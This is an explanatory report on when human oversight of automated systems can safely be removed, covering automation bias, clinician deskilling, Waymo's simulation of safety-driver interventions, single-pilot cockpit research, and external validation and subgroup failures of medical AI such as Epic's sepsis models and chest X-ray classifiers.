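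In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the figures. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors may remain, but the pattern matches the earlier one in an almost entirely new set of studies.

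Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people, but not how the AI performs without them.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a separate part of the task. This was an exploratory finding, and other features of those experiments may explain it. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to settle the matter. If the finding holds up, some employers choosing between a full human check and none would do better to give the person a separate part of the job.

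### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This tendency, called automation bias, raises $m$, sometimes by a lot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

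In the experiment, these readers missed between about half and four fifths of the software's errors. A hospital that knew only their accuracy with correct suggestions might have expected them to miss about a fifth. However, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and no hospital would buy software with that error rate. Readers who see one error in a thousand films could well be less watchful, but the experiment did not test that.

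*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews similar problems among people who supervise AI agents. People are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own, so the share of errors a human fallback catches depends partly on what the screen shows first. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents often assume that code is correct once it passes its automated tests, and those who do add little protection against faults the tests miss.

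Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotation between jobs and practice that maintains skills. They do not conclude that employers should give up on human oversight. A high miss rate is therefore a reason either to remove the person or to improve their working conditions, and a company has an incentive to choose the cheaper option. It could even make its fallback look useless by giving one reviewer far too many cases. A fair study would compare the system alone with the system plus a human fallback that someone has seriously tried to make work.

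### Skill loss

Automation can also make people worse at the task itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

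The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload over those months could explain part of the fall. It was also short, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow, level off or reverse with practice. Still, a fall of a fifth within months among experienced doctors is large enough to take seriously.

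If the loss is real, it affects a removal decision in two ways. The doctors become a weaker fallback, so a catch rate measured in the first month may overstate how much they catch by the end of the year. They also become an easier benchmark. Software that found adenomas in 25% of patients on its own would do worse than the doctors did before the AI arrived, but better than they did afterwards. A hospital should therefore measure its human benchmark before it introduces the software, or use doctors who have not worked with it.

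### Re-running the safety driver's interventions

A supervised car's crash record gives $J$, the rate for the car and driver together, but the company wants to know $s$, the rate for the car alone. If the driver introduces no errors, $s$ equals $J$ divided by $m$, the share of dangerous failures the driver misses. A driver who catches nine out of ten dangerous failures therefore makes the car look ten times safer than it is. With such a driver on board, 275 million miles without a death would show only that the car alone is no more than ten times as deadly as human drivers.

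Drivers often take over when nothing would have happened, so counting interventions is not enough to measure what the human adds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what Waymo's cars would have done if the driver had not taken over, based on 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019.

For each intervention, they took the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment the driver took over. They ran the same version of the driving software on this data to simulate where it would have steered the car over the next few seconds. They then checked whether that path crossed the recorded path of anyone else on the road.

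When the simulated car's path crossed another vehicle's recorded path, a real crash would not always have followed. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the driver took over and kept going, the car behind had no need to brake, so it would appear to run into the simulated car. In such cases Schwall and colleagues replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. If the vehicles still touched, the researchers estimated how severe the impact would have been.

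Fewer than 0.1% of interventions, 27 in all, led to a simulated contact. The supervised cars also had 19 real contacts, some as minor as a slow bump from behind. Driverless cars had one more in 65,000 miles. The supervised record shows only the 19 real contacts, but the supervised cars might have had 46 without the drivers' interventions. If the 19 would have happened anyway, the drivers prevented 59% of those 46.

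Safety drivers were much better at preventing angled collisions, which are typical of junctions, than rear-end collisions. Of 15 angled collisions, 14 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened without the driver's intervention, compared with 2 of 16 rear-end collisions. A safety driver can do little about a car that hits theirs from behind at a red light. On comparable American roads, angled collisions account for 24% of fatal crashes and rear-end collisions for 5%. The supervised record therefore left out mostly the more dangerous kind of crash.

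The results were still fairly good for Waymo. No contact, real or simulated, was severe enough to make life-threatening injuries likely, and in all eight of the most severe contacts, another road user had broken a rule or driven badly. But Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles are too few to say much about severe crashes.

The simulation also has weaknesses. It gave each road user one fixed reaction, whereas a real driver might have been looking at a phone, so some simulated crashes might never have happened, and some interventions that seemed to make no difference might have prevented one. Waymo also built the car, the simulator and the models of human behaviour, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Waymo itself accepts in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor driving is enough by itself.

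The drivers' catch rate may not apply elsewhere either. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. A company with less careful drivers would have a higher $m$, and more of its cars' failures would appear in its supervised record.

Crash records from driverless cars need no such simulation, but a company can collect them only after it has removed the driver.

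### One pilot in the cockpit

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of the cruise, with two pilots who check each other. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as keeping both on duty.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined flight scenarios one by one, including fires, fuel leaks, storms and sick passengers. For each, they considered what the second pilot contributes and what could replace that contribution. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

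*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the first experiment, which used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a passenger became increasingly ill; in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. One pilot left the simulator and waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. About two minutes after the remaining pilot called for help, a researcher brought the absent pilot back. The returning pilot then had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes to imitate sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

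During the medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. Workload could become high during the hydraulic failure, though it varied a lot between crews. The experiment was intended only to find problems, and it included too few crews to estimate how often such errors would happen.

In the second experiment, five crews flew an A320 simulator in Braunschweig to study sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom, according to EASA. Four of the five reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not the rest period had just been cut short. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test a fire that starts while the second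 pilot is asleep.

Earlier research found that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger, and find and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

The second pilot also watches the first. In an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect this as well as a human colleague. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would usually notice later than a second pilot, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew. The researchers also found no technical substitute for cross-checking that works in all situations. Toilet breaks were another problem, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours and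 the solo period could last two and a half hours.

The researchers concluded that equal safety with one pilot "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that one pilot is more dangerous, since nobody measured an accident rate. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. But the proposal depended on showing equal safety, so the missing evidence counted against it.

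EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This is a cautious way to gain experience, but it has the same problem as supervised miles. A thousand uneventful flights with a new warning system and two pilots will not show what the second pilot contributed unless the airline records what each pilot noticed and corrected.

The Munich crews also had trouble following the 15-minute rule. Pilots considered it unrealistic for a captain to sit idle during an emergency. An assessment that assumes everyone will follow a rule can therefore overstate safety. Noncompliance is also a problem outside simulators. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission for single-pilot flights in certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski,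 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Two industry groups questioned the decision and asked the agency to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*).

### What a removal study should measure

To estimate $s$, $m$ and $w$, a study has to record what the system would have done alone in each case, what the person did, and what the right decision turned out to be. A hospital can save the software's reading before the radiologist opens the film, then follow up the patient later. A car company has to re-run interventions, as Waymo did.

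The number of system failures limits how precisely anyone can estimate $m$. It takes about 100 failures to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. If the system fails once in 1,000 cases, collecting that many failures takes about 100,000 cases. Testers can reduce the number of cases by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, but people who know they are being tested may be unusually alert.

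The study should also sort failures by type, severity and conditions. Suppose supervisors catch 90 of 100 failures by day and 10 of 100 at night. The overall catch rate is 50%, which describes neither shift. Removing the supervisors would let through 90 more failures by day but only 10 more at night. But 90 failures already get past tired supervisors at night, so the company should find out whether shorter shifts would help before concluding that nobody is needed then.

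## Validation at new hospitals: how medical AI fails when its surroundings change

A study at one hospital can measure how often software fails and how many of those failures the doctors there catch. Companies then sell the software to other hospitals, where the patients, scanners and records are different. External validation tests a finished system on data from places or periods not used to build it. Medical AI has often done worse in these tests than its developers reported, sometimes for reasons that become more serious when no clinician checks the result.

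### What differs between hospitals

A medical AI can perform differently at a new hospital because the patients are different. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that warns of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. At a single alert threshold, the model caught 67% of cases in patients over 69 and wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. In patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore get a different sensitivity and specificity from the same software than a hospital with mostly young ones.

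Patients can differ widely even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of the clinical variables tested were associated with sepsis in a hospital's emergency department, but only 38% were in its intensive care unit.

Equipment and file formats also vary. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images from the original collection. On new patients it flagged every kidney, and its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The main cause was a change in file format: the developers had built the model with JPEG files, and many of the new images were PNG files. The same team collected both sets of images, so this shift came with time, not with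 a move to another hospital.

Record-keeping can change a test result even when the patients and software stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on 198,494 hospital stays and emergency visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The share of patients who counted as having sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

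### When fewer patients are ill

Hospitals also differ in how common a disease is. This changes the share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who have the disease,

$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to invented software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 10,000 patients.

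| Patients who are ill | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Ill patients cleared | Cleared patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 700 | 79% | 300 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 | 0.1% |

When the disease falls from 10% of patients to 1%, the share of alarms that are correct drops from half to a twelfth, even though the software still tells ill patients from healthy ones as well as before. If a clinician checks the alarms, the false ones mostly waste time, but if the software starts treatment by itself, more than nine in ten of the patients it treats do not need it.

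Software that clears patients, such as a program that reports normal chest X-rays, instead becomes more dangerous where disease is more common. If it proved safe in a screening programme where 1% of people were ill, it would wrongly clear ten times as many people per 10,000 in a clinic where 10% were ill, assuming it missed the same share of ill people in both.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

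Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Staff would have received alerts for 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined, not from the move to a new hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points out that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and gave the model no credit for alerts that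 came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Results from later tests elsewhere were not much better. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The AUROC at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the lowest and highest values both came from one network of nine hospitals. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs also had the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients.

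Epic's sepsis alerts often came too late to help in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. Only 15% of sepsis cases began within six hours after an alert. The Houston patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer than those in earlier tests, and Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the results. The cause is uncertain, though, because they also defined sepsis differently from Epic.

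Epic designed the model to prompt clinicians, not to replace them, and at Michigan the clinicians prevented much of the harm it could have caused. They gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it flagged. If the hospital had relied on the model alone, nobody would have been looking for sepsis in the 1,709 patients it missed, and 6,128 patients without sepsis might have received tests or antibiotics for it. The model would probably have become less accurate too, because its inputs included antibiotic orders, so part of its score reflected what a doctor already suspected.

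### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The old version ran silently on the same patients. To compare sites, the researchers found the alert score at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

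| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

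The new version was better than the old one on every measure at every site. The old version's AUROC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still performed well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). When it caught a case, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first such order.

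Even so, at least 74% of flagged patients at every site never developed sepsis. Differences in how common sepsis was explain only part of the variation between sites. If the model's sensitivity and specificity had been the same at MetroHealth as at Oregon, MetroHealth's lower sepsis rate would have meant that only about 8% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The actual figure was 20% because specificity was higher at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, often in people with complicated illnesses. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

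Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which makes the model look more sensitive than it would be in a hospital that relied on it. Counting these patients as missed lowers a sensitivity of 60% to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A doctor in the emergency department can still recognise their sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the model alone would have no way to detect it in that first hour.

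No regulator could have certified one alert score for all four systems and expected the same performance. A score of 37 gave 60% sensitivity at Emory but would have given less at Michigan, where 60% required a score of 14. Using 14 everywhere would have kept sensitivity at 60% or more, but with many more false alarms at the other three. A fifth hospital might have needed an even lower score. Tuning adds another difficulty because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model. A regulator could instead certify a procedure in which each hospital tunes the model, picks its alert score using past patients and then tests that score on later ones. Wong and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the results, so even the 60% describes past patients and is not a forecast of sensitivity for later ones.

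Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version without tuning, at Epic's suggested threshold of 25, in three hospitals around Boston. It caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by a single highest score, as researchers usually do. They took that score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and from the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't select scores this way because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead checked the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alarms for every true one. Software that treated patients by itself would have to act on scores as they came, so the lower AUROC is closer to the figure a hospital would need.

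Clinicians' decisions also affect the data that the model uses. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no comparable drop, so it is hard to say how much the model depends on clinicians' suspicions. Those suspicions also affect the test data. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so cases nobody suspected could not count as misses.

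### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Software can also score well by picking up on something other than the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, built a neural network to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

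The first figure was misleading even for the two original hospitals. Tested on each hospital's films separately, the network had an AUROC of 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. It did better on the mixture because 34% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia and only 1% of the NIH's did. In nearly three quarters of the possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy film, the diseased one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank most pairs correctly by scoring Mount Sinai's films higher. Ranking the films by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

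The researchers trained a second network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of films from both hospitals. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and each hospital's markers look different. But the network could usually identify the hospital even from parts of the image without a marker, perhaps because of how each hospital processed or compressed its files.

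Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used such clues by assembling sets of films in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall but the split of cases between hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC on new films from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did at those hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last row is far too large to be chance. A developer who had results only from the original hospitals would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

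Building and testing a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell films taken with portable scanners on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they went back and looked at the images.

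A radiologist can see pneumonia on an X-ray regardless of which scanner took it. Without a radiologist reading the same X-rays, this kind of program might clear a patient with pneumonia partly because the image came from a department where the disease is rare, and it could repeat the mistake for other patients there.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem in Thailand, where it often returned no result. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and a reading could take 10 weeks. In the laboratory, the software identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy, and it could return a result in minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

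The developers had designed the software to reject poor images instead of giving unreliable results. Nurses often took photographs in bad light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. The software also had to upload each image, and staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only 10 patients in two hours.

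The team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patients' records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Without these specialists, patients would have had to choose between a needless journey and no diagnosis.

The software remained accurate in the clinics. In a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), it caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked every image caught 84.8%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's software had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe disease. Testing accuracy on readable images would not have revealed what went wrong in the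 Thai clinics.

### Leaving unfamiliar cases to someone else

The Thai software does not read poor images. This is an example of abstention, in which a system declines cases it may not handle reliably. Epic's first-hour rule has a similar effect. Abstention can prevent dangerous guesses, but it works only if someone takes the declined cases. In the later Thai study, 31.5% of patients needed a referral because of disease, poor vision or unreadable images. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of people with diabetes and 31.5% of those screened needed a referral, each of its 200 specialists would receive more than 4,000 patients.

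A developer can also raise a system's accuracy on the cases it accepts by having it decline more cases. Anyone judging whether the system can work alone should therefore include the declined cases in the total and consider what happened to those patients. Declined cases are unlikely to be spread evenly across clinics, since a clinic with poor lighting will have more of them than one with a good dark room.

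Abstention works best when the input is visibly wrong. A check on file type would probably have stopped the kidney model before it flagged every infant. But the Indiana chest X-rays were ordinary, and a program that screens out unusual images might have accepted all of them. Such a program also can't detect from one film that a disease has become rarer or more common, because each film may look normal.

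### Testing at more hospitals

Developers can test a model at several outside hospitals before they sell it, which would have revealed the failures of both the pneumonia network and Epic's first model. How well these tests predict performance at the next hospital depends more on the number of hospitals than on the number of patients. If a model works at four hospitals chosen at random, the same formula as for a test with no failures gives 95% confidence only that it fails at fewer than 53% of hospitals. To get that figure below 5%, developers would need 59 hospitals without a failure. Hospitals that volunteer for studies are not a random sample, and many are large teaching hospitals with research staff.

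Each site needs its own correct diagnoses to compare with the software's, and experts don't always agree on them. IDx-DR, another program for diabetic eye disease, had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in an earlier trial. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared it with Polish and Indian graders and reported 95.9% sensitivity and 68.5% specificity. The rate of false alarms among healthy patients was more than three times as high, but some of the difference may come from how strictly the graders judged the images.

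Alternatively, every hospital could test the software on its own patients before using it, as both Patel and Wong and their colleagues recommend. This can reveal a wrong threshold or an unusual patient population that no outside study included. But testing is slow at small hospitals, which have few cases. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If they were similar in size, each would need nearly three years to collect 299 cases, the number needed to show a miss rate below 1% if the software misses none. By then the hospital might have a new version of the software. Small hospitals could pool their cases, but only by assuming that the software works equally well in all of them.

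A local test also covers only the period when the hospital ran it. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over their study, which ran from March to August and so included no full winter.

### Silent trials

Kwong and colleagues discovered that their kidney model no longer worked by running a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its results. They first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised its AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEG files raised it to 0.85. They then retrained the model, and its AUROC was 0.91 in a second silent trial on new patients. The first trial took about five months and affected nobody's treatment.

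Silent trials can find faults that tests on old records miss. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such trials, gives as examples broken data links and studies that excluded patients based on information not yet available when the prediction was made. But silent trials delay any benefit and require staff to follow up patients. They are also not always possible, as in Wong and colleagues' study, where the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off for a test. Researchers have yet to agree on how to run silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* argues for common rules.

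Nobody acts on the results of a silent trial, so it can't show whether patients do better or how staff respond to alerts. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts, for example. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC of the hourly scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

Removing clinicians from a task also causes a distribution shift, because the software uses some of what they record when they examine patients, order tests and write notes. A silent trial would not detect this shift, even at the same hospital with the same patients and machines, because the clinicians are still recording that information during the trial. The hospital can partly prepare by withholding from the software, during the trial, any information that would no longer exist afterwards, but it would still have to find out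 which tests nobody would order.

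## Better on average or better for every group

A hospital can test software on its own patients, choose a threshold that suits them, and still leave one group of patients worse off when it removes the radiologists. To avoid this, it has to compare performance group by group. It therefore needs to know which groups to check, but records often don't identify the groups on which software does worst.

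### Groups hidden inside a label

Developers usually train medical software on broad labels such as "abnormal" or "fracture". Each label covers several kinds of case, and the software may do far worse on one kind without anybody noticing, because nobody recorded which kind each case was. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

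One worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model trained on public chest X-rays from the NIH detected it with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The model was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

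| Task | Measure | All cases | Weak group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.77 without a chest drain |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 90.0% for subtle fractures |
| "Abnormal" limb X-ray | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.76 for worn joints |

The gap for worn joints probably harms few patients, since joint wear is rarely urgent. The gap may also come partly from poor labels, because only 60% of such films were originally labeled abnormal.

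Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding weak groups. An expert can list the kinds of case in advance and label the test images accordingly. This revealed the problems with hips and limbs, but it would miss any kind the expert didn't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the software's errors, as the radiologist did with the chest drains, but may miss a pattern among very rare cases. A program can also cluster images that the model treats as similar, then compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error one. The same method found nothing useful in the limb X-rays.

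*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one possible reason clustering fails. Developers train networks to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a technician took the image. If such a difference causes the errors, clusters based on the information the network keeps may not show it. Searching by recorded details can also miss failures, because failures don't always follow those details, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. Any group found by searching for errors will look bad partly by chance, so testers should confirm the result on new cases.

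### Ill patients labelled healthy

Some groups are easy to identify from hospital records. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of X-rays: 371,858 images from Boston, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the NIH. They measured how often the models labelled ill patients "no finding", which they called underdiagnosis. A program that reports normal X-rays by itself also decides which patients get that label, and no radiologist sees those X-rays afterwards.

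In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income Americans. Rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were more likely to label these patients healthy, rather than just making more errors of every kind on them. In the NIH data, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, though only 37 test films from patients over 80 had the "no finding" label.

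*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model on the Boston data and found that its underdiagnosis rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pointed out that the groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. With a single threshold for everyone, such differences can produce unequal error rates even if the model recognises disease equally well in every group. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for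 in assessing bias*.

Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists had overlooked disease in Black patients, the test would mark a model wrong for finding that disease and right for missing it. The test could then show no gap for a biased model or a large gap for a fair one. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted that their labels might contain doctors' biases.

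A hospital deciding whether to remove its radiologists can leave part of this dispute to developers, because a missed tumour harms the patient whatever caused the error. But it can't ignore the problem with the labels, because if they repeat the radiologists' mistakes, the hospital can't tell from them how many patients the software or the radiologists miss.

How safe a model looks for each group also depends on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that young patients cleared by a model were less likely to be ill than older patients it cleared, because fewer young people were ill to begin with. Yet young patients who were ill were more likely to be cleared than older patients who were ill. A report that gave only the rate of illness among cleared patients would make the model look safer for the young than for the old.

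Models in use in 2026 still show gaps between groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, each for one finding such as pneumonia or a fracture. At the Boston hospital, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 of the models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 films without the finding. At Stanford, it differed in 54 models, with a median gap of 6. No model's AUROC differed significantly by race at either hospital.

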